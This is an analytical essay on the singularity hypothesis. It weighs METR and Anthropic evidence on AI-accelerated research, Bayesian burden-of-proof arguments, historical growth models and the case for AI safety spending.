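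A system that reached 100 percent might still be bad at learning from few examples, learning on the job or having original ideas, because the tasks don't test for these. Ord adds that another system could be far more capable even at software, if it solved harder problems with much less computing power. He also doubts that a longer time horizon would shorten the cycle of self-improvement much, since it measures how long a task can be, not how fast the system works.

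### Tasks that need judgment

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

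The results were much worse on work that needs judgment. In one test, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of METR's own job, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A likely reason is that much of the models' training relies on answers a computer can check, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

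These two tests are more informative about the overtaking claim than another doubling of the time horizon would be, because the claim covers almost all intellectual work, including choosing what to study. They show that the models METR tried had not reached that level by November 2026, but not how far short they fell. METR tested public models, and at least one company has stronger models that it hasn't released.

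The technology writer Ramez Naam raises a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on what their AI systems accomplish in real research. He reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could handle with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because someone has to be able to mark the answer right or wrong.

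METR largely agrees about the tidiness. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests check it. Naam's evidence on growth is less secure, since it covers only a few months. Staff may also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, the source of the strongest evidence of a speed-up, because he thinks it hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has.

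### How much of the research AI does

The feedback claim requires AI systems to do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, has published a direct measure of this share, called the R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

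Anthropic measured its own work and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Still, an increase from almost nothing to a quarter in six months would be hard to explain by rating errors alone. The share can't keep growing at that pace for long, because two more doublings would bring it to about 100 percent.

A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did everything else as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, under the simplifying assumption that a share of work equals a share of time. A larger speed-up would have to come mostly from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

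Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, and in September it reported no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI.

### How much faster research goes

Anthropic then let METR check, and METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal test scores and data on training, and interviewing staff. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks.

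The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had earlier, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR allows for more uncertainty and judges the speed-up to be between 1.3 and 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

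If four-fifths of the extra pace comes from AI, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is slightly below Anthropic's threshold, so METR's central estimates don't clearly contradict what the company said in September. But the threshold is well within the range of uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, that the company has already crossed the threshold.

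The 80 percent is hard to check because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR. Anthropic says it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarizes one part of the reasoning that became public. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it lasted. This argument is reasonable, but it works by elimination, so it depends on having thought of every alternative.

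Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a press report in Spanish, gives METR's reasons for thinking its figure could be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. But the figure could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

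"Two years of progress in one" also depends on the choice of scale, because it compares points gained recently with points gained earlier, at a lower level of the index. If points became easier to gain as models improved, the way minutes did in Fithian's easy stretch, the line would steepen without any change in the pace of research. This explains a gradual bend more easily than a sudden kink, because a smooth change of scale can't remove a kink. According to Rodriguez, the line steepens suddenly, around October 2025.

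In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR considers this very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. If AI made a bit more than half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

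The other is a series of official estimates. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documentation for one model gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, its documentation for another gave 1.7, and METR then arrived at 1.9. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, so the series is not clear evidence that the speed-up itself is growing by the week. With public models alone, Mowshowitz says, one could still argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change in pace.

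### Whether the loop is strong enough

METR's assessment is good evidence for the feedback claim, despite the missing pages. AI systems do more of the research at Anthropic than they did a year ago, and progress has probably sped up as a result. METR found that AI's contribution grew over time. That contribution was also larger than some well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

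The evidence for the super-exponential claim is suggestive but covers only one year. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon doubled for about every four points gained on Epoch's index. If that relationship holds in general, a straight line on the index means exponential growth in the time horizon, and a line that gets steeper, as Anthropic's did, means super-exponential growth.

It may not do so again. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20. If AI assistance gave research a single boost, the models will keep gaining 20 points a year. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, the gains in the following two years could be 40 and 80. METR measured the first year, which is the same in both cases. Staff also told METR that AI still mainly assists with research and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far, so people remain part of the feedback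 loop.

In September 2026, before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loops that might drive an intelligence explosion "not currently strong enough", though they thought the loops were strengthening. METR's newer figures support the view that the loops are strengthening, but don't show that they are now strong enough. A doubled pace shows that AI helps a great deal with research. For a loop to sustain itself, each gain must also bring enough extra help to offset the growing difficulty of the next one, and METR's public figures don't measure that.

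METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration and saw no evidence of a major one in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its view of these obstacles changed several times during the 11 weeks, and it says it isn't confident in the conclusion.

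## How much evidence a strong claim needs

Believers and sceptics can both take METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic as support for their views. Both may be reasoning correctly, because how much a finding should change someone's view depends partly on what they had reason to believe beforehand. Thorstad puts this first among his five reasons for doubt, as the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

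### From miracles to machines

The maxim comes from eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. The blog post *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* quotes David Hume's line "A wise man proportions his belief to the evidence" as a forerunner of the modern wording. Hume thought testimony could establish a miracle only if the testimony being false would be even more miraculous. In 1812 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the idea a numerical form, using an urn that holds a million balls, only one of them black. Drawing the black ball is extraordinary, so a report of it needs stronger proof than a report of drawing a white one.

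The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the wording "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, while discussing claims such as levitation and alien visitors. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who demanded "extraordinary proof", defined it as "unexpected", but people expect different things.

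Deming reads Hume as saying that a claim is extraordinary only if an overwhelming mass of observations directly contradicts it, so a claim that is merely new, or unpopular with experts, doesn't count. By that standard the singularity hypothesis isn't extraordinary. Nobody has a mass of observations in which AI systems as good as human researchers worked on their successors and made no progress. The sceptic is more like a person in one of Deming's examples, who has always lived in the tropics and hears that water can turn solid. All of that person's experience counts against the claim, but it includes only warm water.

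Deming's standard seems too narrow, though. The claim that a particular lottery ticket will win next week contradicts no observation, but it is still unreasonable to believe it without evidence.

Thorstad's definition of an extraordinary claim covers the lottery ticket. He explains in a footnote that an extraordinary claim is an implausible one, meaning it has a low prior probability, and needs strong evidence to become credible. The philosopher Robert Larmer, writing about miracles, likewise says "extraordinary" evidence differs from other evidence in strength, not in type. Thorstad thinks advocates must give "many excellent reasons" for very fast growth, and that it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a few considerations suggest it.

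### Priors and Bayes factors

Bayes' theorem turns this reading into arithmetic. The web page *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* writes the maxim out with one extraordinary explanation competing against several mundane ones. When the only alternatives are that a claim is true or false, the theorem reduces to one line:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A prior probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 changes the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. The priors and factors below are illustrations, not estimates for the singularity hypothesis.

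| Prior probability | After a Bayes factor of 10 | After a Bayes factor of 100 | Factor needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 999 |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99 |
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 4 |

Two people can agree on the strength of the evidence and still end up with probabilities of 9 and 71 percent because they started with different priors. Much of the dispute over the singularity hypothesis is therefore about priors, even when people seem to be arguing about the latest results.

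IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* objects to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, because strong evidence can look ordinary. Suppose a lottery has ten million numbers, and a newspaper prints the winning one 99 times out of 100. Before the paper is read, the chance that a given number has won is one in ten million. If the paper prints that number, the chance rises to 99 percent. The report has a Bayes factor of about a billion, because a misprint could show any of millions of numbers and would very rarely show this one. The objection works against Sagan's wording but not against Thorstad's reading, which requires only that the evidence be strong.

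Nobody can calculate the factor this precisely for evidence about AI. Suppose the chance of finding a doubled pace of research is 90 percent if growth is going to be super-exponential and 30 percent otherwise. METR's finding would then have a factor of 3, which would raise a prior of 1 percent to only 3 percent, but a prior of 20 percent to 43 percent.

Thorstad's demand that the claim be supported by many reasons also makes sense in these terms. Three independent pieces of evidence with a factor of 5 each have a combined factor of 125, enough to raise a prior of 1 percent above one half. But the factors can be multiplied only if the evidence is independent, and several of the proponents' arguments share the assumption that a more intelligent system is also a better designer. If that assumption is wrong, those arguments all fail.

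Sceptics can also overcount evidence. Besides the low prior, Thorstad's reasons for doubt are diminishing research productivity, bottlenecks, physical limits and the slow growth of intelligence relative to hardware. If the prior is low because growth processes usually slow down for reasons like these, a sceptic who lowers it further for each reason is using the same evidence twice. Thorstad says the growth rates are unusual, but he doesn't give a number for the prior or say exactly which evidence it already includes.

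### History as a reason for a low prior

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish near the surface go first, and each later catch takes longer. His examples come from several industries:

- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
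- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent.
- The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) found the eighteenfold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law.

The drug figures imply that productivity halved about every nine years. They are the hardest to interpret, because approvals depend on what regulators require as well as what chemists can find. In agriculture, yield growth per research dollar fell by almost half in twenty years, though yields kept rising.

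Human research has slowed partly because people must master a large stock of knowledge, and Thorstad allows that AI researchers would find this easier. But he thinks the main cause is that the easier discoveries have already been made, which leaves harder problems for AI researchers too.

This is decent evidence that research gets harder, but much weaker evidence that progress will slow. Chip companies kept transistor counts doubling for decades by raising their research effort by about 7 percent a year, and in growth models the outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty. The data support a low prior on the singularity hypothesis for anyone who thinks the supply of research labour will stay roughly fixed, but the hypothesis is that it won't stay fixed.

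A curve can fit the data for a long time and still give a bad forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used two thousand years of population estimates to forecast an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, a date evidently chosen as a joke. Their curve went wrong within about a decade. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

It is a single case, and people remember it because it failed. Growth also slowed because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a cause that doesn't apply to machines. Still, the case shows that a curve can fit the past very well and be almost useless as a forecast, and this is true of every curve in this subject.

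### History as a reason for a higher one

One critic of Thorstad, the commenter on *Summary* who preferred economic arguments, considers accelerating economic growth one of the more robust patterns in world history. The critic doesn't find it extraordinary to suppose that the pattern will roughly continue.

The evidence the critic cites is by the economist David Roodman. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The core of his model is:

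growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output, and s and B are constants. This is the economists' equation dA/dt = kA^r in another form, with r equal to 1 + B, so output reaches infinity at a finite date if B is greater than zero. Roodman adds random shocks that carry forward, so an epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. The median date for output to reach infinity is 2047.

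Roodman readily says that the data are poor. The figure for 10,000 BCE is four million people multiplied by 400 dollars a year, an estimate of bare subsistence, and the next data point comes five thousand years later. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plainer account of the same work, Roodman (2020) explains that most growth in output until 1800 was population growth. For most of its length, Roodman's curve is therefore a population curve, like the one von Foerster extended in his failed forecast, so the two rival priors draw on much of the same history.

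The model also fits worst for the periods with the best data. Roodman tested it by fitting it to the data up to each date and predicting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and every figure since 1990 has been low relative to them. A hyperbola with his value of B that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by more than 6 percent a year in 2019. In fact, world output had taken 19 years to double by then, an average growth rate of less than 4 percent a year. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no long-run acceleration.

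According to the fitted model, the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the model has the right structure, so nobody should use it as a prior. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman wrote that with data this bad, it isn't obvious that we learn more from the mathematics than from a verbal debate. He also found it plausible that growth speeds up in separate episodes, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that the last one is behind us. But he pointed out that the episodic view doesn't necessarily imply a calmer future. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of growth eras and extrapolated that the economy would double within days or weeks in the next one.

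*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by a colleague of Roodman's, notes that even when ideas get harder to find, growth can accelerate if higher output leads to more people. One possible explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that families in rich countries became smaller, which broke that link. This would make the record more relevant to AI, because AI could restore the link if higher output paid for more automated researchers.

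If this is right, history supports the conditional claim that growth will accelerate again if AI can replace human researchers. It provides little evidence about whether AI can. This history is also about world output rather than machine intelligence. The critic grants this but argues that if economic growth did explode, a very large rise in intelligence alongside it would hardly be surprising. That seems fair for the claim that machines overtake people, but it gives no reason to expect intelligence to follow a particular curve.

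Roodman doesn't take infinity literally either. He reads it as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could explode or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

### Choosing among starting points

There are other starting points, and Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* treats the burden of proof as a choice among them. He wrote it while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He thinks that when people react to a claim with "that's too wild", there is usually some simple way of looking at the claim that makes it improbable. For example, most startups don't become Google, so a founder who predicts that hers will has a lot to prove.

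Simple ways of setting a prior for claims about AI give answers that differ by orders of magnitude. Karnofsky gives a 15 to 30 percent chance that this century is, in one sense or another, the most important in history. Treating this century as a random draw from humanity's past and an equally long future gives a prior between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. He argues that the present is unusual enough to justify about 1 in 1,000, even before looking at AI in detail. Moving from that prior to his own estimate requires a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430, and he acknowledges that this leaves a burden of proof.

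Another report he uses bases its estimate almost entirely on how long people have been trying to build AI and how much effort they have put in. They started only in 1956, so the effort in the coming decades will be large compared with all the effort so far, and success in that time wouldn't be so strange. The report's central estimate of the chance of human-level AI is 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

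In *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), Karnofsky describes analyses like this as mainly a rebuttal of "the idea that there's a giant burden of proof here". He also discloses that most of the reports come from his own organization. The analyses weaken that idea for the arrival of human-level AI, but not for what happens afterwards. Someone who starts with a 20 percent probability for human-level AI must start with a lower one for an intelligence explosion that requires it.

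### The burden grows with the claim

Adding parts to a claim can't make it more probable. The table splits the super-exponential claim into four components. The first is the feedback claim, and the first two together make the overtaking claim. The probabilities are again illustrative, and each assumes that the components above it are true.

| Component | Probability, given those above | Probability of all so far |
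|---|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of AI research and speeds it up | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Within years of matching human researchers, AI far surpasses the most capable people | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Growth is super-exponential during this process | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| It stays so through several orders of magnitude | 0.3 | 0.048 |

With these numbers, the overtaking claim is more than eight times as probable as the super-exponential one. If a critic proved that super-exponential growth can't last through several orders of magnitude, the last figure would fall to zero, but the overtaking claim would stay at 0.40. Most of Thorstad's argument is about how long fast growth can last, so it applies mainly to the lower half of the table.

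Evidence for a weak version also gives little support to a strong one. If Anthropic's data made the first component certain, raising its probability from 0.8 to 1, the probability of all four would rise only from 0.048 to 0.06. A defender who cites AI-written code as support for a thousandfold increase in intelligence still has to argue for the other three components.

Such a product is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a claim look improbable by cutting it into more pieces and giving each a cautious-sounding number. If all four probabilities had been 0.9, the product would have been 0.66. People also often forget that the later probabilities must be conditional on the earlier ones. Someone who thinks super-exponential growth unlikely in general might think it quite likely in a world where machines had already overtaken everyone within a few years. And if several routes lead to the same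 outcome, such as the four that Genewein and colleagues describe, the total must include the chances of reaching it by the other routes.

Karnofsky's own forecast is a chain of this kind. In 2021 he put the chance that AI would automate essentially all the work behind scientific and technological progress by 2100 at about two in three. If that happened, he thought there was at least a one in two chance that humans would soon cease to be the main force in world events, and if they did, at least a one in two chance that whoever replaced them could build a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplied together, the three come to about 17 percent. Someone who finds the galactic step absurd can drop it, which leaves about 33 percent for the part that would matter most to people now alive.

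### Who has to show what

Sagan wrote that the burden of proof "should fall squarely" on those who make the proposals. Thorstad similarly says that his reasons for doubt put a burden on the advocates, and that they haven't met it. "Burden of proof" can mean a duty in conversation, where people who assert something should be ready to argue for it. It can also refer to how probable the claim is given all the evidence, which doesn't depend on who spoke first or who argued badly.

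If Thorstad is right that Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments fail, advocates of the singularity hypothesis have not met their burden of proof. But a failed argument should leave a reader's probability about where it was before, whether that was 1 percent or 20 percent. The probability should fall a little if the reader would have expected good arguments to exist by now if the hypothesis were true. An unmet burden therefore leads to low credence only when the prior is low, and Thorstad argues less for a low prior than for the rest of his case.

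Confidently denying a claim also requires strong evidence. Someone who lowers their probability for a claim from 20 percent to 1 percent needs evidence about 25 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Thorstad says it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. His arguments may justify that confidence about his own version, in which intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude, but not about the overtaking claim. That claim could still be true despite diminishing returns, bottlenecks and a ceiling, provided the ceiling is well above the human level.

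Deming warns that people often use Sagan's maxim to end an argument without giving reasons. In one of his examples, geologists called it an extraordinary claim that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago, although other researchers had found glass spherules and raised levels of iridium in sediments of that age. Thorstad doesn't do this, since he gives four further reasons and answers objections. Believers can also assert claims without giving reasons. Another commenter on *Summary* complains that people announce that AI will cure death within our lifetime as if it were common knowledge.

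### Believing and acting

People insure their houses without believing that they will burn down. A precaution is worth taking when the probability that it will be needed, multiplied by the loss it would then prevent, exceeds its cost. If a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth taking at any probability above 2 percent, which is far below the point where anyone would say they believed a claim. The argument over priors still matters, because on the illustrative figures the measure would be worth taking against the super-exponential claim at 4.8 percent but not at 1 percent.

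Thorstad answers by pointing to what else the money could buy. In his interview with Into AI Safety, he says effective altruists, who try to do the most good with each additional dollar, have moved hundreds of millions of dollars or more a year towards AI risk and away from charities that can save a life for about $5,000. The host, Jacob Haimes, estimates that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024. If health charities could have used all of it at $5,000 a life, it would have saved 36,000 lives.

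Haimes suggests that the 180 million dollars is tiny beside private investment in AI, which he puts at about 150 billion dollars that year. Thorstad replies that the movement's own standard is the best use of the next dollar, so technology companies' spending is no excuse. He is surely right, and the relevant comparison is between the two uses of the 180 million.

A calculation of expected lives saved easily favors AI safety over bed nets. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, spending that lowered its probability by one in 220,000 would save about 36,000 lives in expectation. But nobody can measure whether a research grant lowers the probability by that much, by a hundred times as much or not at all, whereas researchers have counted the children who survive because of bed nets. Even if the singularity hypothesis is quite probable, the grant could be worthless, for example if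 it paid for safety methods that don't work on later kinds of AI. Thorstad makes this point about distant threats, and adds that future generations may be richer and better informed, so it could make sense to leave the work to them. That is good advice if the danger is far off and comes with warning, but not if the transition begins soon and takes a few years.

Very small probabilities raise a further problem, which Thorstad, borrowing a colleague's term, calls fanaticism. If we choose by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a large enough benefit beats any certain good. He isn't sure where he stands on this, and he concedes that decision theories that avoid the result have serious problems of their own. A chance of several percent is far too large to raise this problem, but the amount by which one donor changes that chance may be small enough to raise it.

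Looking into a claim takes even less belief than insuring against it. Sagan thought people should pursue the extraordinary, and considered research on reincarnation worth continuing. A rule that AI companies report how fast their systems improve would be a small burden, and would be useful even if only the feedback claim were true. Other actions require much more belief. In one of Thorstad's examples, people who expect a singularity soon have their brains scanned or frozen while still alive, hoping it will bring them back in digital form. They would need to be very sure, because both procedures are fatal.
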